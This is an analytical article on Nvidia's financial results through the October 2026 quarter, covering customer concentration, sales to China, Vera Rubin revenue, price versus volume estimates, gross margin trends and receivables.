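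On the November call, Kress estimated that the main frontier labs would account for about 15% of Data Center revenue this year. It is the only figure she has given based on who uses the hardware rather than who buys it. Data Center revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 was $271.9 billion, and 15% of that is about $41 billion. The estimate probably includes capacity that labs rent through clouds, but the transcript contains neither a definition nor a list of the labs. Google and Meta also develop leading models, but Nvidia counts them as hyperscalers, so all work on frontier models could well account for more than 15%.

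The difference between buyer and user can also make demand look less diverse than it is. Hyperscalers rent out many of their own GPUs, and their tenants include thousands of ordinary companies, so some of the $60.1 billion in Hyperscale revenue depends on a very wide group of users. A neocloud can also find a new tenant if a hyperscaler leaves, as long as computing power remains scarce. The difference between buyer and user would matter most in a downturn, when hyperscalers could stop renting from neoclouds before they left their own data centers idle. ACIE orders might then fall with Hyperscale orders or even before them.

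### Customer concentration

Nvidia also discloses how much revenue comes from its largest direct customers, meaning those that buy from Nvidia itself. A direct customer may be a cloud company or an AI lab, but it may also be a distributor or a manufacturer that builds servers for someone else. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name the customer.

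| Period | Direct customers with at least 10% of revenue | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 quarter | 23% and 16% | 39% |
| July 2026 quarter | 16% | 16% |
| First half of fiscal 2026 | 20% and 15% | 35% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 | 16%, 15% and 13% | 44% |

Customer concentration fell sharply over the year in the quarterly figures but rose in the half-year figures. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) points out that the figures cover different periods, and that the customer behind 16% of sales in the July quarter is not necessarily one of the three in the half-year list.

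The half-year and July-quarter figures together imply that three customers provided about half of Nvidia's revenue in the April 2026 quarter, and possibly more, even allowing for rounding in the percentages. These three, the largest customers of the half-year, bought about $78 billion of Nvidia's products over the six months. Only one customer reached the 10% threshold in the July quarter, so the three can have bought at most about $35 billion in that quarter ($15.4 billion for one and just under $9.6 billion for each of the others). They must therefore have bought at least about $43 billion in the April quarter, when Nvidia's total revenue was $81.6 billion.

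Nvidia's final customers may have changed how they bought, since it's unlikely that the customers themselves changed so much in three months. Revenue from direct customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many server manufacturers are based, rose from $12.0 billion in the April quarter to $27.0 billion in the July quarter, while revenue from US customers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. When a hyperscaler orders through several Taiwanese manufacturers, its purchases appear under their names and it can drop off the list of large customers. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its Data Center revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

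The drop from 39% to 16% is therefore weak evidence of diversification. The largest direct customer could be a manufacturer serving several cloud companies, and the figure would then overstate Nvidia's dependence on one end user. It could also understate that dependence if a hyperscaler spreads its orders among several manufacturers.

### The missing sales to China

Nvidia doubled its revenue while selling almost no AI processors to data centers in China. In its forecasts for the October 2026 and January 2027 quarters, Nvidia assumed no revenue from China for Data Center compute, which covers processors and the systems built around them but not networking. In the July quarter, shipments to China of data center products from Hopper, an older generation of GPUs, made up less than 1% of Data Center revenue, or under $0.9 billion.

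The October 2025 quarter, the base for the comparison, also included almost nothing from China. Sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, were only about $50 million that quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. Losing the Chinese market therefore had little effect on the 103% growth rate, though it did lower revenue. Huang put the opportunity in China at about $50 billion a year at the time, or $12.5 billion a quarter, which is 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the October 2026 quarter. His estimate may be generous, because Nvidia wanted access to that market.

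US and Chinese restrictions keep Nvidia's AI chip sales to China near zero. The United States requires licenses to export advanced AI chips to China, and has granted some for small quantities of the H200, a Hopper GPU, to particular Chinese customers. Each chip must pass an inspection in the United States before it goes to China, which subjects it to a 25% US import tariff. Nvidia has not been able to pass any of that tariff on to buyers. The Chinese government has also restricted purchases, so looser US rules alone would not bring the sales back. Nvidia has shipped only a fraction of what its licenses allow, and in the first half of fiscal 2027 it took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 chips and parts that it no longer expected to need.

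US policy was still changing in November 2026. 东方财富网 lists new US export rules among the uncertainties facing Nvidia. On the day of the results, the company announced a board committee on national security and export controls to strengthen its contacts with the US government.

Nvidia's revenue by location can make its business in China look stronger than it is. Customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought $7.9 billion of its products in the July 2026 quarter, nearly twice as much as a year earlier and 8% of total revenue. The figure covers every kind of product, including chips for PCs, and is based on where the direct customer has its headquarters. If a Chinese manufacturer buys GPUs and builds them into servers for a data center in another country, Nvidia records the revenue under China.

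## Price, volume and the new Vera Rubin systems

Nvidia's revenue could have doubled because it sold more chips, charged more for them, or sold more equipment around each chip. Nvidia publishes neither unit counts nor average prices, so nobody outside the company can calculate exactly how much each factor contributed. Public figures suggest that most of the increase came from higher sales volume.

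Price and volume are harder to separate when the products change. Suppose a customer who bought 100 GPUs last year at $40,000 each buys 100 newer ones this year at $60,000. Revenue rises 50%, although the customer bought the same number of GPUs and Nvidia did not raise the price of any product. This is a mix effect, meaning the average price changed because customers moved to a different product. If each newer GPU also does three times as much work, the customer is buying three times as much computing at half the price per unit. How much of the growth comes from price and how much from volume therefore depends on whether volume is measured in GPUs, racks, gigawatts of data center capacity or amount of computing.

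### What a Vera Rubin rack contains

In the Vera Rubin NVL72, the 72 GPUs do most of the calculation, while 36 Vera CPUs prepare the data and direct the work. NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, joins the GPUs through switches inside the rack, so they can share a model too large for any one of them. Other network chips link the rack to the rest of the data center.

Nvidia also sells equipment for use alongside the rack. In its August results, Nvidia lists Spectrum-6 network switches and a storage system based on its BlueField-4 processor. Another product, the Groq 3 LPX, is a separate rack with a different type of chip that generates a model's answers quickly.

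Selling whole racks raises Nvidia's revenue per GPU even if the GPU's price stays the same. A company that builds its own servers can buy GPUs from Nvidia, CPUs from Intel or AMD, and switches from another supplier. If it buys an NVL72 rack instead, Nvidia also supplies one CPU for every two GPUs, along with the switches and network chips.

On the August call, Kress said Nvidia's "revenue opportunity" per gigawatt of data center capacity rose from roughly $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The industry measures data centers by power because the electricity supply often limits how much equipment they can hold.

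These figures reflect both more expensive GPUs and additional equipment, and Kress did not separate the two. They show what Nvidia could earn from a customer that buys the full range. For example, the Vera Rubin figure includes Groq chips, which the NVL72 does not contain.

Nvidia's plans for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use give a rough figure per GPU. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* quotes Kress's estimate that each generation of equipment there could represent about 1.5 million GPUs, or $150–200 billion of revenue. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including all the Nvidia equipment that goes with it. For the 4.25 gigawatts planned first, the revenue comes to $35–47 billion per gigawatt, consistent with Kress's $40 billion. But Nvidia expects the first data centers there to be ready in fiscal 2029, so the estimate may reflect later products and isn't a price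 for Rubin GPUs today.

### Vera Rubin's first quarter

Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August 2026. The platform brought in nearly $20 billion by the end of the October quarter. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) describes this as a record debut.

Nvidia calls Vera Rubin its fastest product ramp, and in dollars it clearly beat Blackwell, the previous generation. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the January 2025 quarter, the first in which it sold Blackwell in volume. But Nvidia was much smaller then, and Blackwell made up 31% of that quarter's Data Center revenue, compared with about 19% for Vera Rubin in the October 2026 quarter.

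Hyperscalers put Vera Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Blackwood points out that Nvidia gave no shipment count or average selling price for the platform. If the Ohio figures applied, $20 billion would correspond to 150,000–200,000 GPUs, or about 2,100–2,800 racks, though this is only a guide to the scale.

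Data Center revenue was $107.6 billion, so products other than Vera Rubin brought in about $88 billion (figures below in billions of dollars).

| Data Center revenue | October 2025 quarter | July 2026 quarter | October 2026 quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 0 | close to 0 | nearly 20 |
| Everything else | 51.2 | 89.0 | about 88 |
| Total | 51.2 | 89.0 | 107.6 |

Vera Rubin accounts for only part of the doubling. Excluding Vera Rubin, Data Center revenue rose 71% over the year and Nvidia's total revenue rose 68%. Two-thirds of the annual increase had happened by the July quarter, before the new platform shipped in volume.

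Compared with the July quarter, however, revenue from other Data Center products fell by about $1 billion, so Vera Rubin accounted for all of Data Center's growth over those three months. Nvidia could not meet all the demand for its products, and the new racks need the same limited memory and manufacturing capacity as older ones. Without Vera Rubin, it could probably have built and sold more Grace Blackwell systems, so subtracting the full $20 billion probably overstates what the launch added to revenue.

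Older products also seem to account for most of the $7.8 billion by which total revenue beat Nvidia's $108 billion forecast. In August, Kress expected Vera Rubin to supply about 20% of Data Center revenue in the quarter, or roughly $20 billion, and its actual revenue was about the same.

The most important of these is Grace Blackwell, which combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's earlier Grace CPU. It made up about two-thirds of Data Center revenue, or roughly $42 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of the January 2026 results. In 东方财富网's transcript of the November call, Kress attributes the latest growth in sales to hyperscalers to Vera Rubin and the continued strength of Grace Blackwell. If Grace Blackwell still supplied two-thirds of Data Center revenue excluding Vera Rubin, it brought in about $58 billion in the October 2026 quarter, nearly three times as much as Vera Rubin.

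The rest would be Blackwell GPUs in other types of server, separately sold CPUs and networking, and the remaining Hopper sales. Hopper sales had already shrunk to about $2 billion in the October 2025 quarter, according to VectorShift. The switch from Hopper to Blackwell had therefore largely happened before the year began, so it was not the main source of the year's growth.

### Computing and networking

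Nvidia has also split Data Center revenue into compute and networking. In the October 2025 quarter, compute revenue was $43.0 billion, up 56% from a year earlier, and networking revenue was $8.2 billion, up 162%, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. In the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia reported compute revenue of $60.4 billion, up 77%, and networking revenue of $14.8 billion, up 199%.

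Amounts in the table below are in billions of dollars. Compute revenue for January 2026 is Data Center revenue minus the networking figure from SiliconANGLE (2026). The July 2026 split is an estimate based on Kress's statement that networking grew 18% from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Compute | Networking | Networking per $100 of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 43.0 | 8.2 | $19 |
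| January 2026 | 51.3 | 11.0 | $21 |
| April 2026 | 60.4 | 14.8 | $25 |
| July 2026 | about 71.5 | about 17.5 | $24 |

Networking revenue grew much faster than compute revenue until April 2026, and then at about the same rate. SiliconANGLE links the earlier growth to demand for NVLink, which Nvidia counts as networking. A customer that moves from separate servers to NVL72 racks therefore adds to networking revenue even if it buys no more GPUs.

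If networking made up the same share of Data Center revenue in the October 2026 quarter as in the July quarter, it brought in about $21 billion and compute about $86.5 billion. Compute revenue would then have risen 101% over the year and networking revenue 158%. Compute would have accounted for $43.5 billion of Data Center's $56.4 billion increase.

Under the same assumption, networking revenue would have been about $16.5 billion instead of $21 billion if Nvidia had still sold $19 of networking for every $100 of compute, as in October 2025. The higher ratio therefore added roughly $4–5 billion, or about 8% of Data Center's increase. The rest of networking's growth was in proportion to compute's.

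That calculation leaves out Nvidia's CPUs, which fall under compute but are still a small business. Kress said in August that Grace CPU revenue had passed $5 billion over twelve months in which Data Center revenue was $277.8 billion. CPUs will probably matter more because Nvidia also sells Vera without GPUs. CoreWeave, Meta, Nscale and OpenAI have adopted it, and Kress expects CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028.

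### Estimating volume from electric power

Kress's figures for revenue per gigawatt allow an estimate of volume without chip prices. Dividing each generation's revenue by its figure gives the data center capacity that the equipment would fill.

For the October 2025 quarter, $2 billion of Hopper revenue at $18 billion per gigawatt gives 0.1 gigawatts. The remaining $49.2 billion, counted as Blackwell at $25 billion per gigawatt, gives 2.0 gigawatts. For the October 2026 quarter, $20 billion of Vera Rubin revenue at $40 billion per gigawatt gives 0.5 gigawatts, and the remaining $87.6 billion at the Blackwell rate gives 3.5 gigawatts.

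| | October 2025 quarter | October 2026 quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center revenue | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion | +110% |
| Estimated capacity sold | 2.1 gigawatts | 4.0 gigawatts | +93% |
| Revenue per gigawatt | $24.6 billion | $26.9 billion | +9% |

Capacity grew by a factor of 1.93 and revenue per gigawatt by a factor of 1.09, which together multiplied revenue by 2.10. At the earlier revenue per gigawatt, the additional capacity would have brought in about $47 billion of the $56.4 billion increase. The remaining $9 billion comes almost entirely from Vera Rubin's higher revenue per gigawatt.

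The weakest assumption is that Nvidia earned the same $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell equipment in both years. The growth in networking suggests that the figure rose by a few percent, and newer versions of Blackwell may have raised it further. But for price to have contributed as much as volume, the figure would have had to rise by about 40%, to $35 billion. That would be close to the figure for Vera Rubin, which Kress presented as a large step up.

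The $25 billion may also be too high, since it assumes that customers buy nearly everything from Nvidia. VectorShift reports that customers had deployed 9 gigawatts of Blackwell by the time of the January 2026 results. Data Center revenue for fiscal 2026 was $193.7 billion, or $21.5 billion per gigawatt. The comparison is loose because some of this revenue came from Hopper and Nvidia had sold some Blackwell systems before the year began. Using $21 billion in both years would lower the estimated growth in capacity only from 93% to 90%.

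The number of GPUs probably grew by less than the gigawatts of capacity they fill, because a newer GPU usually uses more electricity than the one it replaces. The amount of work the equipment can do grew by more than the capacity. Kress said Vera Rubin handles 30 times as much work per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra, the most recent version of the previous platform. With 60% more revenue per gigawatt, that would mean the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 95%. Nvidia has an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, and ordinary workloads may gain far less. But even a doubling of work per megawatt would make computing cheaper, despite the higher price of the racks.

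### Other evidence on volume

Customers' building plans also point to rapid growth in volume. In August, Kress said Nvidia's neocloud partners would end 2026 with 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, up from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That is a 167% increase in total capacity, but sales growth depends on how much the neoclouds add each year. They would add about 5 gigawatts in 2026, so if they had added 2.5 in 2025, for example, their yearly purchases would have doubled. The forecast doesn't include the amount added in 2025, and it covers only one group of buyers.

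A rare GPU count is available for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which plans to deploy 2 million more GPUs between the October 2026 quarter and July 2028, according to Kress. That averages 250,000 a quarter. The order includes Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and the later Rubin Ultra, Peddie reports, so even this count combines products with different prices. There is no equivalent count for the previous year, and most of the deliveries are still to come.

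Outside estimates of chip shipments depend heavily on their method. An analyst can divide Nvidia's revenue by an assumed price per GPU, but can't use the result to test whether price or volume caused the growth, because it already assumes the price. Sales by TSMC, which makes the GPUs, are closer to a physical count, but they include AI chips for Nvidia's competitors, and TSMC delivers Nvidia's chips well before Nvidia can sell a finished rack. Server makers' sales come later in the supply chain and include memory and other parts, so they can rise when those parts become more expensive even if the number of servers does not.

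### Rental prices and scarcity

Cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour or under contracts that last years. In November, Kress said rental prices were rising for every generation of Nvidia's GPUs. Customers were renewing multi-year Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price, and rents for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, had risen more than 60% since its launch. Every hyperscaler and neocloud that Nvidia serves was using all of its Nvidia computing power. Clouds were already sold out a year earlier, according to VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 results.

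An older GPU normally loses value as faster ones arrive. If its rent rises instead, users want more computing than the newest chips can supply. Rising rents would therefore be good evidence that a shortage, not weak demand, was limiting Nvidia's sales, and would help explain why revenue from older products stayed near $88 billion while Vera Rubin was arriving.

The rental figures come from Nvidia, which benefits if lenders and customers believe that its GPUs hold their value. "Up to twice" describes the largest increases, and the average could be much lower. Renewals of contracts signed when rents were low will also show larger increases. An independent index of the prices customers pay for the same GPU and contract length would be a better measure. Hourly rents can jump during a shortage while most capacity remains under older, cheaper contracts.

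Rents rose even though the price of AI output fell. Kress said the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies usually charge for, had dropped nearly 60% since May. A GPU would now have to produce almost 2.5 times as many tokens an hour to earn the same revenue. Better software and more efficient models can provide some of that gain. AI companies may also be accepting lower profits per hour of computing, in which case high rents would be harder to sustain.

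Rental prices are a poor guide to what Nvidia charges. Rent covers electricity, buildings, staff and financing as well as the GPU, and it responds quickly to shortages, while Nvidia agrees to many of its sales well before delivery. Kress said all customers pay the same prices, and that Nvidia allocates scarce products mainly according to whether a customer has its data center and funding ready. When rents rise faster than Nvidia's prices, the immediate gain goes to the cloud companies that already own the GPUs.

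Nvidia is raising its prices as memory becomes more expensive. Kress said in August that the increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 February 2027. So they added nothing to revenue in the October 2026 quarter, although Nvidia may have made smaller price changes earlier.

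## Gross margin

Nvidia kept $74.80 of every $100 of revenue in the October 2026 quarter after paying the direct cost of what it sold. It expects to keep only $71 to $72 in the January 2027 quarter, mainly because memory chips have become much more expensive.

### What gross margin measures

Gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

Nvidia's cost of revenue includes chip manufacturing, memory, packaging and testing, the other parts in a rack, and final assembly. When Nvidia no longer expects to recover what it paid for some parts, it lowers their value on its books (a write-down) and adds the loss to that quarter's cost of revenue.

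Apart from write-downs, the cost of a product affects gross margin when Nvidia sells the product, not when it buys the parts. According to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), Nvidia's inventory had risen to $39.7 billion. Its cost of revenue for the quarter was about $29 billion, so it held roughly four months of inventory. A jump in memory prices can therefore take several months to affect gross margin.

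In the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia's operating income was 66.9% of revenue (its operating margin) and its net income was 56% (its net margin). Gross margin measures what Nvidia earns on each product once the design exists. It excludes the cost of the design, because engineers' pay is an operating expense.

Gross margin differs from markup, which compares the price with the cost. At a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia charges $100 for goods that cost it $25.20, or about four times their cost. Because costs are such a small part of the price, a modest change in margin means a large percentage change in costs. If the margin falls from 74.8% to 71.5%, the cost of the goods behind each $100 of sales rises by 13%, from $25.20 to $28.50.

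### The October 2026 quarter

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, with gross profit of about $86.7 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. (These rounded figures give 74.9%.) The margin was 75.0% in the July 2026 quarter and 73.4% in the October 2025 quarter.

Nvidia's gross margin has fallen by 0.2 percentage points since July, which cost it about $0.2 billion of gross profit. Over the year, the margin rose by 1.4 points, which added about $1.6 billion. Gross profit rose by almost $45 billion over the year, so nearly all of the increase came from higher sales.

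Nvidia had forecast a margin of 74.0%, plus or minus half a point, so the result was above the top of its range. Kress credited a favorable product mix, according to the call transcript in 东方财富网. But the $19.6 billion of revenue that Nvidia added since July had a gross margin of only about 74%. Vera Rubin accounted for about that much revenue, so its margin was probably close to 74% if the margin on older products didn't change.

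### Gross margin since 2023

The margins below follow GAAP and come from Nvidia's quarterly results releases. Some of the gross profits are calculated from the margin and revenue.

| Quarter | Gross margin | Gross profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 64.6% | 4.6 |
| July 2023 | 70.1% | 9.5 |
| January 2024 | 76.0% | 16.8 |
| April 2024 | 78.4% | 20.4 |
| October 2024 | 74.6% | 26.2 |
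| January 2025 | 73.0% | 28.7 |
| April 2025 | 60.5% | 26.7 |
| July 2025 | 72.4% | 33.9 |
| October 2025 | 73.4% | 41.8 |
| January 2026 | 75.0% | 51.1 |
| April 2026 | 74.9% | 61.2 |
| July 2026 | 75.0% | 72.1 |
| October 2026 | 74.8% | 86.7 |

The gross margin rose by almost 14 percentage points in the year to April 2024. Data center GPUs, which sell for a higher multiple of their cost than gaming chips, grew from a little over half of Nvidia's revenue to most of it, and demand for them exceeded supply.

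Gross margin then fell by more than five percentage points by the quarter ending in January 2025, the first in which Nvidia sold Blackwell in volume. A new platform usually costs more to make at first because fewer chips pass their tests, testing takes longer, and suppliers spread the cost of new production lines over a small number of racks. With Blackwell, Nvidia also began selling many more complete racks, which contain a lot of parts from other companies. It probably earns a smaller markup on those parts than on its own GPUs.

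S&P Global (2025) expected the margin to settle in the mid-70s once Blackwell was in full production, and suggested the high 70s might not return until fiscal 2027 or later. The margin reached 75% in January 2026 but has not gone higher. Even so, Nvidia's gross profit in the October 2026 quarter was more than four times what it earned when its margin peaked in April 2024.

### The H20 charge

Gross margin fell to 60.5% in the April 2025 quarter, the lowest in the table, mostly because Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and parts orders. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. This left Nvidia with finished chips, parts, and binding orders for more parts that few customers elsewhere wanted.

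The charge went into cost of revenue. Nvidia had revenue of $44.062 billion and gross profit of $26.668 billion, figures that follow from subtracting the July 2025 quarter from the half-year totals in Nvidia's August 2026 release. The margin can be calculated with and without the charge:

With the charge: 26.668 ÷ 44.062 = 60.5%

Without the charge: (26.668 + 4.5) ÷ 44.062 = 70.7%

The charge therefore took about ten points off the margin, although it didn't change the price or production cost of anything Nvidia sold. Gross profit fell by $2 billion from the previous quarter, but would have risen by about $2.5 billion without the charge.

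Without the H20 charge, Nvidia's gross margin would have been 70.7%, still its lowest since July 2023. Blackwell's early costs also hurt the margin that quarter, but the much larger H20 charge made this harder to see.

A write-down can also raise the margin later. If Nvidia sells goods after writing them down to zero, it records the revenue but almost no cost. In the July 2025 quarter it reversed $180 million of the H20 charge, which lifted the margin from 72.0% to 72.4%.

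Gross margin was 14.4 points higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, but only about 4.2 points higher without the H20 charge. Nvidia's non-GAAP figures also include the charge. The company reported that its non-GAAP gross margin fell from 75.5% in fiscal 2025 to 71.3% in fiscal 2026. The charge accounts for about half of that drop.

The 70.7% margin, which excludes the $4.5 billion charge, is a better guide to what Nvidia would earn on its next sale. But the charge was a real loss, and the risk of such losses is a normal part of Nvidia's business because it has to order parts long before it can deliver a rack. The H200 charge in the first half of fiscal 2027 was a smaller loss of the same kind. Writing down 10% of Nvidia's $39.7 billion inventory would take about three points off the margin forecast for the January 2027 quarter.

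### The forecast for 2027

Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the January 2027 quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to the outlook reprinted by TechPowerUp. Using the middle of the range, the cost of the fall from 74.8% is:

(0.748 − 0.715) × $130 billion = $4.3 billion

The loss would be $3.6 billion at 72% and $4.9 billion at 71%.

Gross profit would still rise, from $86.7 billion to about $93 billion. But the January 2027 quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so gross profit per week would be about $6.6 billion, compared with $6.7 billion in the October quarter. If the forecast is right, the lower margin will cancel out the growth in weekly sales.

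Operating margin would fall too. Nvidia expects operating expenses of about $11 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, which would leave a margin of about 63%. That is almost the same as in the October 2025 quarter, so the fall would undo a year's improvement in one quarter.

Kress expects gross margin to reach its low point in the January 2027 quarter and to be 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028. She first gave both forecasts in August and repeated them in November. She did not raise the January forecast after the better-than-expected October result, which suggests that she attributed that result to which products shipped when, rather than to easing costs.

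### Why the margin is falling

Kress attributes the fall to memory prices. An AI GPU needs a lot of very fast memory next to it, and Nvidia depends on three main suppliers for it. In November 2025 she had warned that input costs were rising, but said Nvidia was working to hold its gross margin in the mid-seventies, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Nvidia held it there for the next four quarters. On the company's August 2026 call, she said memory prices had risen more than it expected and would be even higher in 2027.

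Nvidia has responded by ordering memory years in advance. Its memory commitments had reached $160 billion by August, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Long contracts reduce the risk of running out of memory, but they protect the margin only if they also fix the price.

Nvidia doesn't say how much of its cost of revenue goes to memory. If it were a third, for example, memory prices would have to rise about 40% to raise total costs by 13%, the increase implied by the January forecast. If the share were smaller, prices would have to rise more.

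The early cost of Vera Rubin probably contributes as well, though Kress did not give it as a reason in August. The timing matches the switch to Blackwell, when Nvidia's margin, excluding the H20 charge, was lowest one quarter after the first volume shipments. Nvidia expects the same interval with Vera Rubin.

After Blackwell, the margin rose from 70.7% to 75.0% in three quarters, but for fiscal 2028 Nvidia expects to regain only about one of the 3.3 percentage points it is losing, even with higher prices. Early production costs should fall as output grows, so most of the lasting decline probably comes from memory costs.

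Changes in product mix have mostly raised Nvidia's gross margin. S&P Global put the gross margin on gaming products at about 58% in the July 2026 quarter. If that is typical of Edge Computing as a whole, Data Center's margin was about 76%. Data Center's share of revenue rose from 90% to 93% over the year to October 2026, which would have added about half a percentage point to the company's margin. But Kress said that one Data Center product, the few Hopper chips Nvidia was shipping to China, lowered the company's margin.

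The remaining factor is Nvidia's prices, which will not rise until February 2027, although the company is already paying more for memory.

If Nvidia raised its prices by as many dollars as its costs rose, its gross profit per unit would stay the same but its gross margin would fall. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $25.20 to make, and the cost rises to $28.50. If Nvidia raises the price by the same $3.30, it still earns $74.80, but on a price of $103.30, so its margin falls from 74.8% to 72.4%, in the middle of the range it expects for fiscal 2028. To keep the margin at 74.8%, it would have to raise the price by about 13%.

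The forecast is therefore consistent with Nvidia passing on higher costs without adding its usual markup. This check is rough, because memory prices are still rising and next year's products will differ. But it shows why a lower margin in fiscal 2028 would not necessarily mean that Nvidia earns less on each rack.

### Can a margin near 75% last?

A company that sells goods for four times their direct cost gives everyone it deals with a reason to try to capture some of the difference. The argument that Nvidia's margin can't last has four premises:

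1. Nvidia's largest customers can replace some of its chips with their own.
2. Other chip companies can offer similar products for less.
3. Suppliers of scarce parts can charge Nvidia more.
4. The shortage of AI computing, which lets Nvidia charge high prices, will end.

#### Customers' own chips

Designing a chip is expensive, but the cost is largely fixed, so companies that need millions of chips, such as the hyperscalers and the largest AI labs, can save money by designing their own. On the August call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out that Nvidia was investing in OpenAI and Anthropic while both were designing chips. OpenAI had just described its chip, Jalapeño, as better than Blackwell.

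Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models, and only in one company's cloud or service, while Nvidia's systems also prepare data and train models and are available in every cloud. He expected the labs to keep using Nvidia's systems as they expanded worldwide. He also argued that the buyers Nvidia groups under ACIE don't want custom chips, because they need someone to supply the whole system.

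Hyperscale revenue rose 71% over the year, so the 2026 figures show no sign that hyperscalers are buying less. Nvidia doesn't seem to expect that to change next year. Kress said capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers would rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, or a little over 60%, while Nvidia forecasts that its own revenue will grow by about 75%.

Nvidia's sales can keep growing while its market share shrinks. When hyperscalers can't get enough chips of any kind, they can buy everything Nvidia will sell them and also install chips of their own. Custom chips could also reduce Nvidia's gross margin without replacing many of its chips, since a customer with a credible alternative can hold out for a lower price.

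#### Rival chip companies

AMD and other companies that sell AI chips could accept a much lower margin than Nvidia's and still make a good profit. Nvidia argues that data center owners should compare chips by how much work their data centers can do with the power available, not by price.

Huang put the total cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $60 billion and said Nvidia's share could be $40 billion. On those figures, if a rival sold equipment for the same data center at 20% less than Nvidia's price, the customer would save $8 billion, or roughly 13% of the total. The rival's equipment would then have to do at least 87% as much work per gigawatt to be the better buy. At half Nvidia's price, it would have to do at least 67% as much.

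These thresholds leave out electricity and other running costs, and Huang had an interest in choosing figures that favored Nvidia. The thresholds still show that a rival can't win on price alone if its chips are much less efficient, and that Nvidia's advantage would shrink quickly if a competitor came close on performance.

Nvidia is preparing to raise its prices, which would be hard to do if it were losing business to cheaper competitors. But the shortage of computing power would also help rivals sell whatever they could make, so the 2026 figures are not a fair test of whether customers would choose Nvidia if they had more options.

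#### Suppliers

The evidence is strongest for the claim about suppliers. Memory makers are charging more, and Nvidia expects this to reduce its margin by about three percentage points. TSMC could also raise its prices, since no other manufacturer could quickly take over production of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs.

In reply, Kress said Nvidia had worked closely with all three memory suppliers for years and was helping them expand. Kerravala reports that its supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. Kress also argued that memory is expensive because of the same AI boom that drives Nvidia's growth. If she is right, expensive memory still reduces Nvidia's margin, but memory would probably become cheaper if demand for AI weakened. That would offset some of the damage to Nvidia, unless long contracts obliged it to keep paying the old prices.

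#### The end of the shortage

Nvidia would find the other three pressures easier to resist while customers want more than it can make. In August the company expected supply to limit its sales until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. If that is right, the strongest pressure on its prices is still more than a year away.

Kress was less definite about long-term prices and margins. Asked about them in November, she said she was confident in Nvidia's pricing because the company designs its hardware and software to work together. According to 东方财富网, she did not rule out adjusting prices in response to competition.

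Nvidia forecasts that its gross margin will fall below 75% in the near term. It is less clear whether the margin will settle a few points lower or keep falling. For it to return to the 64.6% of April 2023, Nvidia would have to cut prices by about 29% with costs unchanged, or its costs would have to rise by about 40% with prices unchanged. The forecast for January 2027 implies about a third of that cost increase.

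## Revenue, cash and Nvidia's financing of its customers

In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia's revenue rose 18% from the previous quarter, but the cash its business generated fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion, mostly because customers had not yet paid their bills. Nvidia was also spending heavily on shares in AI companies, including some that buy its products, and in August it agreed to guarantee data center costs for OpenAI. Critics argue that Nvidia is financing part of its own growth.

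### When a sale becomes revenue

Under US accounting rules, a company records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, whether or not the customer has paid. For hardware, this usually happens at shipment or delivery, depending on the contract. Orders and advance payments do not count as revenue until then.

Suppose a cloud company takes delivery of $1 billion of racks on 20 July and has 90 days to pay. Nvidia records $1 billion of revenue in the July quarter, along with about $250 million of cost. It records the unpaid bill as a receivable, which is money a customer owes. When the customer pays in October, the receivable becomes cash, and the payment adds no revenue.

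A company may record a sale only if it will probably collect the money. If the customer defaults, the company records the loss as an expense in a later quarter and leaves the original revenue figure unchanged. Revenue can therefore look strong for some time after customers have started to have financial trouble.

### Receivables and collection time

Days sales outstanding (DSO) estimates how long customers take to pay:

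DSO = receivables ÷ quarterly revenue × days in the quarter

Customers owed Nvidia $40.7 billion at the end of April 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the April quarter, and $63.1 billion at the end of July.

April 2026: 40.7 ÷ 81.6 × 91 = 45 days

July 2026: 63.1 ÷ 96.2 × 91 = 60 days

Nvidia attributes the increase to longer payment terms it gave some investment-grade customers, companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. These customers had placed large orders that ship over several quarters. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia's Blockbuster Quarter Has One Ugly Loose End*, cautions that "investment grade" is Nvidia's own description of them.

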